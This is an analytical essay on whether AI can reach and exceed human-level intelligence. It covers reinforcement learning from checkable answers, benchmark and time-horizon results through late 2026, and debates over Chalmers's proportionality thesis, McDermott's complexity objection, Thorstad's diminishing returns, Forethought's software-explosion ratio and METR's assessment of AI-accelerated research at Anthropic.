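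OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. The test's designers wanted to measure how well a system learns something new, which critics said language models couldn't do. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, calls Astra "lightly looped", which normally means that a model passes its intermediate results through some of the same layers again. This is a modest change of architecture, not the fresh start that LeCun has in mind.

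Language models have come this far without a more efficient architecture, but LeCun could still be right that a better one exists. A thirteen-year-old has heard something like 100 million words, while a leading model is trained on at least 100,000 times as many. Since people learn language from so much less, a more efficient design must be possible.

### Rewarding answers that a computer can check

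After pretraining, developers now train models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A common version works like this:

1. The model receives a problem, such as a mathematics question with a known answer or a program to write that has to pass certain tests.
2. It makes several attempts, say 16, and writes out its reasoning each time.
3. A checking program gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0.
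4. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
5. It adjusts the parameters so that every token in the attempts with positive results becomes more probable and every token in the others less so.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

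Because this training no longer rewards resemblance to human text, the model can use any line of reasoning that works, including one that no person has written, just as AlphaGo Zero could play moves that no professional would have chosen. The Chinese company DeepSeek published an early example in January 2025, in which this training alone raised its model's score on an American mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 percent.

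Kaplan published figures that show how much can change after pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, lists these figures for four OpenAI models. The capability index is Anthropic's version of the scale that Ho and colleagues developed, but it uses different units.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
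| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason. Both models predict text no better than GPT-4o but are far more capable. GPT-4.5 predicts text much better than any of these models but is less capable than o1 or o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, rising from 130 to 140 on the index with hardly any change in loss. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because o1 and o3 also spend longer thinking before they answer. But loss clearly doesn't account for most of the difference in capability between these models.

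The method works only if someone can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that it has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new line of research.

### Whether it adds abilities

In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University argued that reinforcement learning doesn't really teach models anything new. They gave the same problems to models before and after this training and measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. The trained models did much better with one try, but the original models caught up and then solved more problems when each model had tens or hundreds of tries.

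An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an untrained model has a 2 percent chance of solving any problem, and training raises that chance to 80 percent on seven problems out of ten but reduces it to zero on the rest. With one try per problem, the untrained model solves 2 percent of the problems and the trained one 56 percent. With 256 tries, the untrained model solves 1 − 0.98^256, or 99 percent, while the trained one solves only 70 percent. Training would have made the model more reliable on most problems but unable to solve some that it could occasionally solve before.

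Two replies appeared within a few months. In one, Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected that a model with hundreds of tries can reach the right number through bad reasoning. When they counted an attempt only if the answer was right and another model judged the reasoning correct, the trained model kept its advantage even with very many tries. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the reasoning by hand and found valid solutions among the untrained models' answers, so lucky guesses explain part of their result but probably not all of it.

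Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems from mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks the trained model succeeded where the original failed no matter how many tries it had. The gains were largest on tasks where the original was weakest, and small on those it already did well.

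Together, the experiments suggest that short training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable and that longer, more varied training can add new ones. But all of them used models much smaller than the leading ones, and I would put less weight on the distinction between improving old abilities and adding new ones than either side did.

Reliability matters a great deal in long tasks. If a proof takes 50 steps, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete it about once in 200 attempts. A second model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will succeed in 60 percent of attempts. With 500 steps, the first model would need about 10^23 attempts and the second about 150. Nobody can make 10^23 attempts, so in practice the second model can complete a proof that the first cannot, even if the first can perform every individual step that the second can.

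### What the training costs

Ord, the philosopher who commented on Mythos, argued in two essays in autumn 2025 that this kind of training is extremely inefficient. In pretraining, a model learns something from every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write tens of thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. Ord estimated that a model gets a thousand to a million times less information per hour of training from reinforcement learning than from pretraining.

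Ord also used charts published by AI companies to estimate how much compute reinforcement learning needs. In these charts, a hundredfold increase in the time a model spends thinking about its answer improved scores about as much as a ten-thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning. From this Ord estimated that it would take about a million times more reinforcement learning to match the step from one GPT generation to the next, which had taken roughly a hundred times more pretraining. The first increases added little to total training compute because companies had been using so little reinforcement learning. Once reinforcement learning made up a large part of that total, Ord expected further gains to require very large amounts of compute.

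For the same reason, *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that rapid progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, but progress had not slowed by November 2026. Anthropic had not used anything like a millionfold increase in computation either, since its figure of under 10^26 operations includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN. Ord's estimates describe the methods of 2025, and developers have presumably found more efficient ones since. Models still learn very little from each long attempt, and this problem gets worse as tasks get longer.

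### What models had done by December 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and nobody knew whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speeds. A computer has checked every step of the proof, which shows that this can happen if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official statement of the problem allows such a force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours.

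The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen it. If Buckmaster is right, the agents had a valuable hint, though completing the proof was still a great achievement. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof for the case without an outside force, also with much help from AI. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was proved with the help of AI in the same month. Nobody who wrote the training text had any of these proofs, so the text can't have supplied them.

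For work outside mathematics, the best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reported that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months and time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025.

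The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon of 27 hours could really be between 12 and 62. Increasing the horizon by the same factor is also harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly increases between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

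Models do worse when the work requires judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a similar test at Epoch AI. Hong gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff had faced in their own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two are about equal on Epoch's capability index. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude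 models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would.

OpenAI reports similar results among its own research staff in *Research acceleration*. In October 2026, agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The rate ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites such data as evidence that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. Both measures are rising quickly, and they probably differ mainly because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, while ordinary work often has neither.

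One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* gives an example of the remaining weakness. Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies entrepreneurship, asked Fable to find an open question in the field and write a paper on it. The model chose a good question, found data on company registration fees in Colorado and Britain, and produced an analysis that Mollick thought better than one would expect from a second-year doctoral student. It could handle each step, but it did not stop when it should have. It answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything, so the paper was 182 pages long.

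### Whether this is AI+

Chalmers set the level for AI at the average human. An average person couldn't do the work of Epoch's researchers either, so Epoch's results don't show that models fall below that level. For work at a computer, the best models of late 2026 probably reach it. Whether they are AI+ depends on the capacity in question.

The case is strong in proving theorems. The best mathematicians had worked on these problems for decades, or for more than 160 years on the Riemann hypothesis. Chalmers's rule about speed complicates this. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours add up to about a century of continuous work, so the agents arguably did quickly what a mathematician would eventually have done. But mathematicians had collectively spent more than a century on such problems without success. A better objection is that the comparison is between one person and a large group of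 agents, so it doesn't show that any single agent is a better mathematician than the best human. Chalmers's inequality, G′(humans) > G(humans), seems to hold for mathematics if we treat the whole system as the thing people built. It is likely but less certain to hold for one model working alone.

Models are not AI+ in their judgment about what is worth doing, and they may not match a competent professional. thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom, because it can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. We admire intelligent people partly for choosing good questions and noticing when a paper is too long, so it would be too convenient to leave these abilities out of the definition of intelligence, as some would.

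Uneven ability makes it hard to say that a system has passed the human level, because there is no single level to pass. People are uneven too, but much less so. Someone who can prove a famous conjecture can normally also understand what a colleague is asking for. A single ranking therefore works tolerably well for people, but it works badly for a system that developers have trained hard on tasks whose results a computer can check. Requiring a model to beat the best person at everything before calling it AI+ would be too strict, since no human is the best at everything and Chalmers asked only for more intelligence than the most intelligent person.

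His fallback was to pick one capacity G and hope that it loosely tracks the others that people care about. The evidence for such tracking is mixed. Models with a higher score on the capability index generally do better work, but Astra and Fable, which have about the same score, were 17 points apart on Epoch's tasks. Loose tracking requires only that some score be high enough to guarantee good work, and nobody knows whether such a score exists.

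Chalmers's example of G was programming. Kinniment and colleagues found that on coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. Those people were good programmers but not the best in the world, so the result falls short of AI+ even for this one capacity, though at the current pace models may soon close the gap.

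## AI systems that help build their successors

Programming is a special skill because people use it to build AI. A model that programs better than its makers might also be better at making models. Its successor would then be better still, and the improvement could repeat.

The extension premise requires only one step, from about the human level to somewhat above it, and human developers can take that step themselves. Reaching AI++, or superintelligence, takes many more steps. A method can work for the first step but not the rest, as Tryon found when his rats stopped responding to selection.

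### Steady gains and shrinking gains

To get from one step to many, Chalmers relies on the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. With G as a system's level and G′ as the highest level it can build, the thesis holds if, whenever system a is above system b,

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

Suppose people are at 100 and can build a system at 110. That system is 10 percent better than people, so it can build something at least 10 percent better than what people can build, or at least 121. The next system reaches at least 133. Chalmers suggests a hundredfold increase as a rough stand-in for superintelligence. At 10 percent per generation, that takes ln 100 / ln 1.1 = 48.3 generations, which rounds up to 49.

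The thesis might be false. In his example of how it could fail, a 10 percent gain leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The total gain never exceeds about 21 percent, however many generations there are. The table also shows two cases in between.

| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 times the start | 117 times | No limit |
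| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% (10% divided by the generation number) | 1.33 times | 1.56 times | No limit |
| 10%, 9%, 8.1% (each nine tenths of the last) | 1.88 times | 2.64 times | 2.65 times |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5% (each half of the last) | 1.21 times | 1.21 times | 1.21 times |

The second row has no ceiling, but a hundredfold increase takes about 6 × 10^19 generations. The third row is a bigger problem for forecasting. Its first few gains look almost steady, and with noisy measurements nobody could tell them from those in the first row, yet the total never reaches three times the starting level.

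Percentages are also meaningful only on a suitable scale. Chalmers acknowledges that if the thesis holds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. Levels of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 are each ten times the last, but their logarithms are 2, 3 and 4, which look like shrinking gains of 50 and 33 percent. He therefore limits the argument to measures that match our intuitive idea of intelligence. This is of limited help because few people have any intuition about whether one mind is twice as intelligent as another. A capacity with natural units, such as the time it takes to write a given program, would be a better choice.

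### Why Chalmers expected the gains to continue

Chalmers lists three "structural obstacles", or reasons why a capacity might fail to amplify itself. Humans may be near the upper limit of possible intelligence. They may be below the "takeoff" point, unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves. Or they may be able to build such a system, but with diminishing returns from there on, which he thought was perhaps the most serious obstacle. Either of the first two would also defeat the extension premise, but the results in Go and mathematics count against both, at least in those fields.

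He nevertheless expected returns to grow, if anything. He thought a 10 percent gain in intellectual ability would probably lead to breakthroughs that improved the next generation by much more than 10 percent. As evidence, he wrote that Alan Turing's design ability differed relatively little from an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

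This argument is weak. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that it relies on a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Nobody denies that returns can be high at the start. The example also switches between intelligence and the ability to design machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without being able to design a computer, and the machines Turing designed couldn't obviously design anything. One could also take the computer as evidence that Turing's design ability was far above average, in which case a large difference in ability produced a large result.

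Chalmers's better reply to the worry that improvement will stop at a local maximum is "hill-leaping", which means going straight to a better design some distance away. In his later reply to critics, he describes ordinary extension as a kind of hill-climbing and expects leaping to go much further. So if one method stops producing improvements, the systems it has produced may find the next.

The transformer replaced the LSTM with a very different design, but this was a smaller leap than it looks. Researchers had already improved networks like the LSTM by adding attention, the mechanism that lets a model compare distant words, and in 2017 a team at Google kept the attention and removed the rest. Leaps also require good ideas, which may become harder to find.

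### McDermott's theorem

The computer scientist Drew McDermott argued in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012) that no method is extendible without limit. *Theorem (informal statement)*, a separate note, states that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, the class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps proportional to a polynomial function of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer that quickly, even if finding the answer takes far longer. Suppose a salesman wants a route through *n* cities that is shorter than 1,000 kilometers. Checking a proposed route only requires adding up the distances. But every known method that is sure to find such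 a route if one exists can take a number of steps that grows exponentially with *n*. If *n* is 100, a computer that performs a billion steps a second needs a thousandth of a second for *n*³ steps and about 40 trillion years for 2^*n* steps.

The traveling salesman problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

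McDermott's version of an extendible method has to produce a series of programs. Each program must solve in polynomial time all the problems of a certain size from an NP-complete class, and that size grows with every step. If P and NP differ, no method can do this.

Chalmers replied that a method need only be extendible by a small, finite amount to get from AI to AI+, so a limit further up doesn't affect the extension premise. He doesn't expect any single method to lead all the way to AI++, but he expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods. By his account, McDermott allows that there could be hundreds of AI+ systems, so the two don't really disagree about whether a method can be extended once.

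Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon gave a more direct answer in their chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They agreed that P probably doesn't equal NP, but pointed out that a system can vastly outperform humans without solving every hard problem efficiently. Humans can't solve NP-complete problems efficiently either. Muehlhauser later wrote that McDermott had agreed with this rebuttal.

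Part of the theorem still applies. If the best method for a problem takes 2^*n* steps, a computer a thousand times faster can handle problems only ten items larger. Intelligence that depended on solving such problems exactly would gain very little from more hardware.

Many practical problems are easier. In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found the shortest possible route through 85,900 points, although the number of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits. A delivery company would in any case be happy with a route 1 percent longer than the shortest. A commenter on *Many common problems are NP hard and why that matters for AI* calls complexity "a soft limit in some circumstances", which seems about right. Gwern concludes that arguments from complexity show at most that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent.

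McDermott also objected that Chalmers never showed that existing methods are extendible enough, a complaint that doesn't depend on complexity theory. This objection was fair, because a definition can't establish how far a method can be extended.

### The superteacher

Chalmers reports that a teacher in the audience at a Berkeley discussion suggested applying I. J. Good's reasoning to education, which is a good test of the argument's form. A superteacher would be someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow.

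Nobody expects a teaching explosion, even though the parody argument for one is almost word for word the same as Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. The form of the argument therefore can't be what makes an intelligence explosion plausible. A teaching explosion would require that people can produce the first superteacher and that the proportionality thesis holds for teaching. Chalmers doubts both. A teacher who is 10 percent better need not produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and the limits of the pupils' brains may make the returns diminish. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* points out that teachers have always taught other teachers without causing runaway improvement in teaching.

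Unlike a teacher, who can't give a pupil a larger brain, an AI developer can give the next model more parameters or a new architecture. Developers can also pass a model's code and data on to its successor intact, whereas every pupil starts out knowing almost nothing. These differences remove the obstacle of a fixed brain, but it is as uncertain for AI as it is for teaching whether a designer who is 10 percent better will build a system that is 10 percent better.

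### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad thinks there are positive reasons to expect the gains to shrink. An earlier draft of *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022) called the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion "implausible". The published version calls them "undersupported", a more modest claim that is easier to defend.

The main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. The remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them, so AI researchers would face this too.

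Computer chips are an even closer comparison, because engineers design them with the help of computers. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of 18. Yet the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of 33 million, because companies kept putting more people and money into the research. Thorstad rightly takes this as evidence for diminishing returns, but it also shows that diminishing returns need not slow progress if the research effort grows fast enough. AI researchers could perhaps multiply quickly, unlike human researchers.

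Thorstad adds that a single bottleneck can slow a whole process, as waiting for laboratory results would slow a fast brain emulation. Improving hardware requires mining materials, building factories and generating power, and nobody can make all of these thousands of times faster at once.

Another objection is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess and Go ratings and in weather prediction. Whether the gains look linear depends partly on the scale. An Elo rating is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds by ten, and a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. The objection is stronger for weather prediction, where people want forecasts that reach more days ahead and have no obvious reason to prefer a logarithmic scale.

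Fast growth can also stop without much warning. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that fitted world population data very well and implied that the population would be infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the population is now a little over eight billion.

These objections concern growth that continues through many cycles. Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns "may not pose a severe threat" to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, and the extension premise requires about that much. Chalmers's timescale is also longer than that of the explosions Thorstad mainly considers, which take minutes to months. A hundredfold increase over 30 years requires growth of about 17 percent a year. That is a high rate to sustain for three decades, but many technologies have grown faster for as long.

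### Forethought's ratio

Whether AI systems doing AI research could overcome diminishing returns is partly an empirical question. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson ask whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating if AI did all the work of AI research and the amount of hardware stayed fixed.

The simplest example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months for the 18. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take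 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. Taken literally, this implies infinitely many doublings within eight months.

The general measure is a ratio, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software here means everything except hardware, and it has doubled when the same hardware can do twice as much intellectual work. Once AI does all the research, each doubling of software takes

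2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1, the doublings take equal time and growth is exponential. If *r* is 0.7, each takes 35 percent longer than the last. If *r* is 3, each takes only 63 percent as long. Forethought gives estimates for several fields, most of them from Epoch AI.

| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (likely range 0.8 to 2.4) |
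| Learning from less data by reinforcement | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure is especially rough. It comes from dividing the median class of algorithm's yearly efficiency gain, about 28 percent, by the yearly growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates, about 7 percent, which gives 4. Boolean satisfiability, which asks whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true, is NP-complete, so by McDermott's standard no method for it is extendible. But the programs that solve it have improved much faster than research effort has grown.

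For AI as a whole, Forethought estimates that *r* is between 1 and 4. The estimate includes an allowance for new capabilities and for improvements made after training, which efficiency studies mostly leave out. The size of the allowance is a judgment, and the estimate depends heavily on it.

The most serious objection to using these figures is that they come from periods when computing power was growing. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, so the extra hardware may have produced much of the progress that the calculation credits to the researchers. Forethought replies that more efficient software also reduces the computation each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more experiments. Developers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of the computation. Tireless AI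 researchers could also spend longer planning each experiment and catch more mistakes before running it.

These replies are reasonable, but small experiments are a poor guide to ideas that work only at large scale. Forethought did not settle whether the transformer was one of these ideas. Gundlach and colleagues later found that its advantage over the LSTM grows with computation, which strengthens the objection. If hardware were fixed, researchers would no longer get the new ideas that become useful with each increase in scale.

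Forethought allows for the objection by lowering its estimate of *r* to between 0.5 and 2. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With *r* at 0.5, software improves eightfold in seven months, and the next doubling takes another eight. With *r* at 2, the formula gives unlimited improvement in less than four months. Even a slowing process could matter a great deal, since an *r* of 0.7 would improve software thirtyfold in the first year.

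The model also assumes that doubling computing power doubles the research done. A commenter in the discussion of *Rebooting the singularity* disputes this, arguing that AI models need exponentially more computation for linear gains in accuracy. Copies of one model also share its blind spots, as copies of an emulated brain would, so a million of them may achieve far less than a million different researchers.

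Progress also can't speed up indefinitely if each generation needs a new training run of several months. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that the accelerating phase would probably end once developers could no longer shorten the time between generations. In the paper-writing example, a minimum of one month per doubling would take effect at the fourth doubling. Software would then no longer improve infinitely within eight months, but it would still improve about a thousandfold in the first year.

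### Faster progress at Anthropic

Since 2025 there has been direct evidence of AI speeding up AI research. The most detailed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, interviewed Anthropic's staff, and had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models.

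METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR concludes overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

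METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration in progress. It attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If progress is now twice as fast as before, that estimate implies that AI use alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. People still direct the research and use the models mainly as assistants.

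In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model gave a much higher figure, estimating on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower.

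The two figures could nevertheless both be right. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) = 1.85

times as fast. This is Thorstad's bottleneck again, with the slow half of the research setting the pace.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's researchers disagreed on some points. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

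Another possible explanation is a change in how people train models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. People could speed up progress for a while by inventing a new kind of training, without any help from AI. But METR's earlier period already includes the first reasoning models, so the change in training is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

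The assessment is good evidence that developers can still extend their method, and that the models it produces help them do so. It is less informative about the proportionality thesis, because METR measured progress per year and the thesis concerns progress per generation. If a company trains new models twice as often and each is as large an improvement as before, yearly progress doubles while the gain per generation stays the same. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Anthropic's computing power was also growing, so its experience can't show what would happen with fixed hardware.

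METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and had little confidence in this conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The word "naive" is important because trend lines predicted the Illinois maize results poorly, and the public can't see most of the evidence about what is producing the AI trend.

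### Where the ideas come from

If gains shrink without new ideas, models that only carry out people's ideas faster won't be enough to keep extending intelligence. In Hong's tests, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and miss the most important findings, which suggests one reason people still direct the research at Anthropic.

This doesn't count against extending a method once, because people can go on supplying the ideas. But it means developers have not yet reached the starting point of Forethought's model, where AI does the whole job. By the earlier arithmetic, if AI sped up the same half of the work without limit, research would go only twice as fast as without AI. To go much faster, models would have to take over part of the other half, which probably includes choosing questions and judging results.

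METR found some signs that fully autonomous AI contributions will soon play a larger role. Forecasters have already underestimated the acceleration once. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected it to be substantial, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has probably already crossed its own safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". That could be true even while people still supply most of the ideas.
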